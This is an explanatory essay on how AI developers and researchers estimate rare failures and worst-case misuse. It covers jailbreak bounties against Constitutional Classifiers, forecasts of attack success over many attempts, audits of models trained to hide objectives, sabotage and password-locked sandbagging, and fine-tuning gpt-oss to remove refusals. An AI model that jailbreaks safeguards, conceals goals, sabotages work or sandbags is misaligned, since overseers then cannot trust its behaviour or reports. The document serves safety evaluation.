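Anthropic has run several large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that monitor a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

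Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and estimate that 183 took an active part. Their mean estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They counted none of the 113 reports as answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to do so by exploiting a fault that let some text through after the classifier had raised an alarm. They excluded it because the classifier itself had worked, though a real attacker could have used the same fault.

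Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's online account of the work, also reports a public challenge in February 2025. In it, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. (Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* credits one universal jailbreak to the bug bounty, apparently meaning this challenge.)

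The two tests used different classifiers. The bounty prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while the later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The public jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that the bounty participants missed one in the prototype. But the two results would be compatible even if the systems had been identical. If each participant counts as an independent trial, a bounty in which none of 183 people succeeded is consistent with a success rate of up to 1.6%, which would produce five or six successes among 339 people. If only one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of finding none.

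The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that answers only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice needs reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. Their own results weaken this argument. Even the hardest of the ten questions had four successful reports at the half-detail standard, so participants could have answered all ten by pooling their methods. These results probably overstate the danger, since many of the highest-scoring replies were long or answered a harmless rewording of the question.

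Later tests did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report four in about 695,000 queries to a system of the older design. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to a newer two-stage system without finding any. Experts outside the bounty then found some in the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Treating the 569,000 queries as independent would have bounded the success rate at about five per million, but only for queries like those the participants sent.

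Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's next system, again without finding a universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate of four in 695,000, they would find none in this many attempts about 32% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. They did find one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

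Finding no universal jailbreak also doesn't rule out narrower ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass minor, because weaker models could find the same software flaws, and says that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also expects people to find more jailbreaks of varying severity, since making any model completely robust is probably impossible.

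## Estimating rare failures and extrapolating to more attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot that refuses a harmful request once may comply if the user sends it again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

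| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers about 63% of the time. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B, unless they are much more common with the other models' wording.

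Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, also found that testing one answer per prompt underestimates risk, but concluded that about three answers reveal most of the observable vulnerability. They drew at most five answers per prompt, from small models. The measured vulnerability can barely increase between three and five answers and still rise substantially by 10,000.

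### Sampling from a less safe copy

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, drawing answers from a less safe version of the model and then correcting for the difference.

To make the copy, they average the model's internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing, and removing part of that direction while the model runs makes it refuse less often. They keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They test different settings on 10% of the requests and choose the one that should give the least variable estimates.

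They then draw k answers from the copy and judge each one. If the original model would give answer x with probability p(x) and the copy gives it with probability q(x), the estimated chance of a harmful answer is

(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one once in five, with each harmful answer 2,000 times as likely as in the original. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. About 100 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, which adds up to 0.05 failures in 500 tries, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

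Real copies make some harmful answers much more likely than others. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but many are ones the original would hardly ever write, so they add almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be too low. For example, half of the original's harmful answers might open with a disclaimer that the copy almost never writes. A run of 500 samples would probably miss all of these and give about half the true figure.

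In the tests, importance sampling matched the 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and it helped most where failures were rarest. The comparison on harmful requests left out any that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates, such as the estimate of a 5 in a trillion chance that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer.

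Steering also requires access to the model's internals. Developers have this for their own models, but outside evaluators of a commercial chatbot usually don't.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

ASR@N is the attack success rate when an attacker can try each request N times and needs only one success per request. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. If a tester tries every request 100 times and uses each request's observed success rate as θ to calculate the result for 1,000 attempts, any request for which all 100 attempts failed gets a θ of zero. The method then predicts that no attempt at that request will ever succeed.

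Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume instead that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives

1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C · N^(−α),

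where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C does not depend on N. The power of N arises because the requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. Near zero, the Beta curve is proportional to θ^(α−1), so the share of requests below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests are very resistant and the success rate climbs slowly.

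Dividing the formula for N attempts by the one for n attempts removes C:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

Suppose 40% of requests give way within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Then 60% survive, and each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4. The forecast is 76% at 1,000 attempts and 90% at 10,000. The simpler method would predict 40% for both, because it treats every surviving request as unbreakable. The 40% is a lower bound on risk, but the 76% and 90% are estimates that could be too high or too low.

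Feng and colleagues estimate α and β by finding the values that best fit the number of successful attempts on each request. They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from samples of 100. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own judge.

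| Attack | True ASR@1000 | Simple method | Beta method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM (a model that writes prompt endings) | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to letters and capitals | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (a reasoning model that rewrites requests) | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points over all 12 combinations, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The individual errors in the results table also average 1.66, although the introduction gives 1.25 for what appears to be the same comparison. The largest individual error was 6.05 points.

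Comparing attacks on a single attempt can also misidentify the most dangerous one, because the ranking can change with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random changes to the text on a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it at 15 attempts. The random changes had an α of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

The formula can be inverted to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict when the success rate would reach 95%. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

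The method assumes a Beta distribution, which passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Of the other three, one was borderline and had the 6.05-point error. The other two clearly failed the test, but the method's forecasts for them were still within 2.3 points. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues haven't established why. They tested only up to 1,000 attempts, so a forecast for 10,000 goes beyond their evidence.

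The basic formula can also overestimate risk, because it predicts that every request will eventually succeed. Some may never succeed, for instance because a filter blocks every reply. In the example above, suppose half the requests can never succeed and α is 0.4 for the rest. The success rate would then reach only 46% at 1,000 attempts and could never exceed 50%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this, but the tester has to estimate the share of requests that can never succeed. After a hundred failed attempts, the tester can't tell whether a request will never succeed or succeeds once in a million attempts.

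### Forecasting the riskiest query

A deployed model also receives new queries, some of which may be riskier than any in the test. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is at most τ. The probability that at least one of n new queries has a chance above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated F from some of their queries and accurately predicted the risk on the rest. However, if no test query has a chance above τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the predicted probability is zero, however large n is.

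To forecast beyond the riskiest query in the test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries they have. They call a query's chance p of producing the behaviour its elicitation probability, and convert it to an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line, extend it to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability. That is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

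A straight line on this plot means that every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same number. For example, suppose the line gives a p of 10⁻³ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻² for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third with each tenfold increase, so p is 10^(−1.33), or 4.6%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

The method relies on a result from extreme-value theory that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three families of curves. CLEVER, the robustness score for image classifiers, uses the reverse Weibull family. Jones and colleagues use the Gumbel family, which produces the straight line. They compare it with a log-normal fit, which describes all the scores with a single bell curve, so ordinary queries largely determine its shape.

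For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They tested four Anthropic models on 100 to 1,000 of the queries and forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts based on a log-normal fit.

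The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers for the log-normal fit. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can change the result considerably.

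Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries would exceed a risk level that no test query had exceeded. The straight-line method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the log-normal fit was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000. Slightly underestimating the highest risks can greatly reduce the number of queries expected to cross a threshold.

Many low-risk queries can also add up to a high chance that at least one produces a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimated this combined risk from 1,000 queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

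Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. This measure takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked each for a key word. Its forecasts of whether the riskiest query's chance of producing the key word would exceed 50% were correct in 75% of cases.

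### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a tester can't expect to see even one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating how often a model outputs a particular rare token. Wu and Hilton fed random strings, such as English words in random order, to three tiny transformers that always chose their most likely next token. The target tokens appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs.

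Two of their methods use importance sampling, but they change the inputs instead of steering the model. They favour tokens that push the model toward the target, then correct the estimate for that bias. This only works if the search finds an input that produces the target; otherwise the estimate is zero.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can estimate the probability of an output that never appears in the samples. It records the model's final activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. Suppose the target output appears only when each part has a certain rare feature, and each feature occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about six or seven will have each feature, but probably none will have both. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion pairs, about 43 of which produce the target,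 so the estimate is about 10⁻⁸. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best overall. But Wu and Hilton expect methods that don't search for failures to matter in harder cases. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

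Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question part of that comparison. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know in a real problem. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

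Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, creates variations on them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If there are eight thresholds and one in ten activations passes at each, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The variations come from a simplified model of the activations, which caused some severe underestimates.

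The best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When underestimates and overestimates carried about the same penalty, Parulekar and Liu's method beat QLD on two of the three models and tied on the third. QLD did better when underestimates carried a larger penalty. On Wu and Hilton's measure, the penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This weighting suits a safety check in which a missed failure would be much worse than a false alarm.

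The Alignment Research Center has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of inputs by its mean, spread and a few finer statistics, then calculates how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation.

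Mechanistic estimation's advantage over random sampling grows as events become rarer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports relative errors below 30% in some cases for events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with similar compute. But the method works only on untrained networks with random weights. The centre's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The centre would consider matching random sampling on that model a major breakthrough, so the approach is a long way from working on a chatbot.

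### When attackers change their methods

All of these estimates depend on where the queries come from. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, and that both may change if the requests do. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

Feng and colleagues' formula uses 100 attempts with ADV-LLM to predict that the method will succeed against GPT-4.1-mini on 74.3% of requests within 1,000 attempts, which is less than a percentage point below the actual rate. But Jailbreak-R1 succeeds on 98.8% of the requests within 200 attempts. The ADV-LLM forecast has almost no search error, but it would understate the risk from an attacker with both methods by about 25 percentage points. More attempts with ADV-LLM would not correct this coverage error.

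Rewording a request can raise the chance of a harmful answer more than repeating it thousands of times. Angell and colleagues had the chatbot Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording.

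They then drew 100 answers to the most effective rewording of each of 100 requests. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 31% of these requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to 64%. Both figures are slightly higher than those from 10,000 answers to the original wordings on the full set. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which rewording works best, but trying all 25 would take only 2,500 attempts per request.

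This also makes Angell and colleagues' successful forecast less impressive. They split the original pool of rewordings at random and used 30% to predict the risk of the other 70%. If they assigned each rewording separately, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both groups. In that case, the test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether it works for new kinds of request.

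Attackers can also learn from their failures, but Feng and colleagues' formula treats attempts as independent. In Jain and colleagues' tests on agents, the attacker won some contests when it could see its earlier attempts but none when it couldn't. A tester who fitted the formula to results from the attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts would have had no successes to extrapolate from.

An unusual attack can make a forecast wrong even if the source of queries never changes. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of including no such query, so the ten highest scores will probably come from other attacks. The straight line may fit those scores perfectly, but it contains no information about the trick. A service with a million queries a day would receive about 100 that use the trick, and about 50 of them would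 succeed.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuously updating the forecast with queries from real use. This would help when attackers change their methods gradually, because the new attacks would enter the sample. But a new trick that works half the time would probably succeed within its first few uses, before there was enough data to update the forecast.

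## Measuring how often a search misses failures that are known to exist

No forecast covers a trick that nobody has tried, but testers can measure how well their search finds failures by running it on systems they know to be faulty. The share of these systems in which it finds the fault is its detection rate, q1. Testers also need its false-alarm rate, q0, which is how often it reports a failure in a system without one.

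Suppose the search then finds nothing in a new system. This happens with probability 1 − q1 if the system has the failure and 1 − q0 if it doesn't, so a clean result multiplies the odds of a failure by

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

The table shows the effect on a tester who starts with a 50% belief that the system has the failure.

| Detection rate q1 | False-alarm rate q0 | Chance of a failure after a clean result |
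|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

The last three rows use rates that Kaur chose to show why a high attack success rate isn't enough to make a failed attack reassuring. If an attack gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but also from 90% of acceptable ones (its false-alarm rate), its failure on a new model is no evidence of whether that model is safe. With a false-alarm rate of 85%, five independent failed attacks are slightly weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failed attack with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

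False alarms are rarely a problem when anyone can check the result, as with an altered image that changes a classifier's label. They matter much more when the result is a judgement, for example that a model is concealing an ability.

### Known-answer tests for attacks

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two automated text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on the chatbot Vicuna. Each attack added 30 tokens to a conversation, and neither produced the chosen toxic phrase more than 8% of the time. These low rates could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak, so the team used the older model GPT-2 to build test cases with known answers.

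The researchers started with text that nearly always has the same next word. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". They then put up to a million token sequences in front of the text, one at a time, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. If "The first name [" comes before "Barack", GPT-2 will probably close the bracket instead. From these results they picked a next token with a probability of about one in a million, and the attack had to find any sequence that produced it.

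ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. At a detection rate of 11.1%, an ARCA search that found nothing would lower the estimated chance of a failure from 50% to only 47%. Brute force solved every case, but only because the team had used it to build the cases. It would be of little use for finding outputs much rarer than one in a million.

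The team also attacked chatbots that accept images, including one built on Vicuna, and succeeded every time by altering the image. They conjectured that better text attacks would work too, and many of the jailbreaks described earlier have since worked.

Defences obstruct attacks in different ways, so a known-answer test on one model may not show how well an attack works against a particular defence. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues therefore plant a failure in the defended network itself (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022). For each test image, they make many altered copies, some well inside the attacker's limit and others exactly at it. They replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to give one label to the inner copies and another to the copies at the limit. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every copy at the limit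 is an allowed input that changes the label. They then run the attack originally used to evaluate the defence and check whether it finds such an input.

Zimmermann's team tried this on 13 published defences whose original evaluations had all overestimated robustness. They required an attack to find the planted failure for at least 95% of images, and 11 of the 13 original attacks did not. One attack, whose code let part of the network change while it ran, found the failure for only 4% of images. After the team fixed this error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure. It also cut the real defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

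Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used an attack that pushed each image away from whatever label the network gave it, so it sometimes corrected images that the network had mislabelled. The test can't catch this mistake, because the altered network always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, the defence made the test too easy, and random changes found the planted failure more than 75% of the time.

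Testers can make the planted failures harder to find by shrinking the region of inputs that change the label. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random changes to the input succeed much less often. A pass shows that the attack beats chance on planted failures of a chosen difficulty, but it doesn't give a detection rate for natural failures, which may be harder or easier to find. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke real defences.

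### Finding out why an attack stalled

A low score on a known-answer test shows that an attack is weak but not why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) developed six automatic warnings for gradient attacks, each with a suggested fix.

| Warning | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to compute | Use an approximate gradient for the step that causes the problem |
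| Tiny changes to the image make the loss jump | Average over many nearby images |
| The attack passes through a failure but returns a later image that isn't one | Keep the best image found |
| The loss is still improving when the attack stops | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Include the whole defence in the attack |
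| The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Use a different loss |

The third problem occurs in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. The sixth warning is a known-answer test, because an attacker who can change an image without limit could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so a change of label must be possible.

The team used these warnings to repair the evaluations of seven defences, testing each on 100 images. The robust accuracy of defensive distillation fell from 95% to 1% once the attack could compute a usable gradient. A defence that combined several networks had been tested with only ten attack steps, and 100 steps reduced its accuracy from 48% to 0%. The accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All fell from 67% to 9%, but two warnings still appeared for some images. These warnings were probably justified, since Tramèr and colleagues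 had already reduced the accuracy of a version of that defence to 0.16%.

Six newer models also triggered the sixth warning under two of AutoAttack's attacks, on at least two of the ten images checked for each model. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, though they didn't demonstrate a stronger attack on the six models. They also caution that an evaluation with no warnings could still miss failures.

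### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Auditors of a language model may be looking for a hidden aim that affects many kinds of answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted such an aim in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on invented documents in which reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training, have 52 strange preferences, such as liking chocolate in any recipe. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences. It began acting on the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to act on any preference it attributed to reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this tendency.

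Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of the training data, in which about one document in 10,000 described the preferences. They found these documents after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only send the model messages and failed after more than 70 hours.

The training data seems to have mattered more than the weights, because one successful team didn't use the weights. That team wrote the opening words of the model's replies, and some of the model's continuations mentioned the fictional study behind the preferences. Marks and colleagues conclude that the fourth team could in principle have solved the puzzle through messages alone, which would make its failure a search error.

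A single game can't establish a detection rate, and people can't replay it once they know the answer, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead use an AI agent as the auditor. Their benchmark has 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

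The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Success rose to 58.0% with the best added tool, which has a second model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the chat format. Some tools that revealed useful evidence didn't help, often because the agent neglected or misread them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler text-completion tool, the agent never used it.

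Detection rates for individual behaviours differ widely from these averages. Using chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one group of models. An auditor who assumed a 35.5% chance of detection on every run would calculate that ten runs have about a 99% chance of finding a given behaviour at least once. For a behaviour detected in 1 of every 16 runs, the chance is only 48%.

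AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because it has no clean models and the agent must always make ten guesses. If people could check every guess and discard the wrong ones, q0 would be close to zero. A clean audit with the best tool would then lower a 50% chance of such a behaviour to 30%.

Anthropic did include clean models when it tested its audit procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two clean ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations,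 but averaging the scores hid this evidence.

Five models are too few to establish the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. At 95% confidence, finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. To show with the same confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, the auditor would have to find 29 saboteurs out of 29. The three saboteurs were also relatively easy targets because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to escape detection.

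### Models that conceal a capability

A capability test underestimates a model that sandbags (performs below its real ability). Researchers imitate this with password-locked models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), these models learn to copy a weak model's answers to ordinary prompts and a strong model's answers to prompts that contain a password. Anyone who knows the password can measure the hidden ability and calculate how much of it another test misses.

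In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two password-locked models and three benign ones. The team that built the models had also given some of them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They flagged all three benign models and only one of the two password-locked models.

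In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, and the auditors identified the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

This is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know the most a model can do. They can train it on a correct example and use the higher score, without deciding whether the original low score was due to sandbagging. However, the example must come from the task being tested, because training on other tasks, where the models weren't sandbagging, didn't restore the concealed ability.

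### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted failures overestimates the rate for natural failures if those are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training like theirs changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity. A behaviour that develops from many diffuse influences may leave fainter traces. The hidden aim in Marks's game depended on facts that some training documents stated outright. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of goals they developed in training. Any efficient black-box search would also miss undetectable backdoors of the kind described earlier, however well it detected other failures.

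Kaur also notes that if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a detection rate measured on a reference model that doesn't do this will overstate how often the search finds failures in the first model.

Planted failures can also be unusually hard to find. Marks and Sheshadri trained their models to keep secrets, whereas a model with an accidental flaw might admit to it or show it openly. A model that decides to sandbag might explain its plan in its written reasoning, but one trained directly to give weak answers has no plan to write down. In Anthropic's audit, the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models did, which made the saboteurs stand out less. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have been enough to expose all three.

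AuditBench gives some idea of how much the planting method matters. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If false alarms are negligible, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 50% chance of a hidden behaviour to 33% at the higher success rate and 44% at the lower. Sheshadri's team don't know which training method best represents future models, so they recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of model. An auditor who worries more about missing a failure than about a false alarm should use the lower rate.

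The evidence that planted failures are a useful guide is better for image classifiers. Most of the attacks that missed Zimmermann's planted failures had also missed large numbers of natural ones, and the improved attacks found more of both.

Testers can also measure a search against natural failures that others have found. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human competitors, and it found 69% of the failures that the competitors found. Its detection rate on all natural failures is probably lower, because that figure counts only failures that people could find.

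## How AI developers and evaluators estimate worst-case misuse before release

Before a company releases an AI model, it has to judge how much harm a determined misuser could do with it. Here the set X of allowed cases is the range of possible misusers, who differ in skill, money, patience, tools, and whether they can download the model's weights or only send it messages. A capability test gives only a lower bound on what they could achieve. How close that bound is to the maximum depends largely on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a similar dependence in red teaming.

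### Fine-tuning an open-weight model to do harm

The judgement is hardest to reverse for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw the model later or suspend a user's account, and users can retrain it until it stops refusing. Developers had often reported only how frequently the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this leaves out attackers who alter the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the researchers trained a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might.

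The team imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts, which cut refusals to almost zero without much effect on its general abilities.

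For biology, they also trained it to search the web while it worked. The training data included public and internal biology questions, and lab protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors. The released model scored about 0% on Gryphon Free Response, a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, because it always refused. The fine-tuned model beat the expert score of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in lab protocols.

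Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Scores on harder, professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from poor time management, misused tools and giving up too early.

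Wallace and colleagues compared these results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a "High" model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit biological knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

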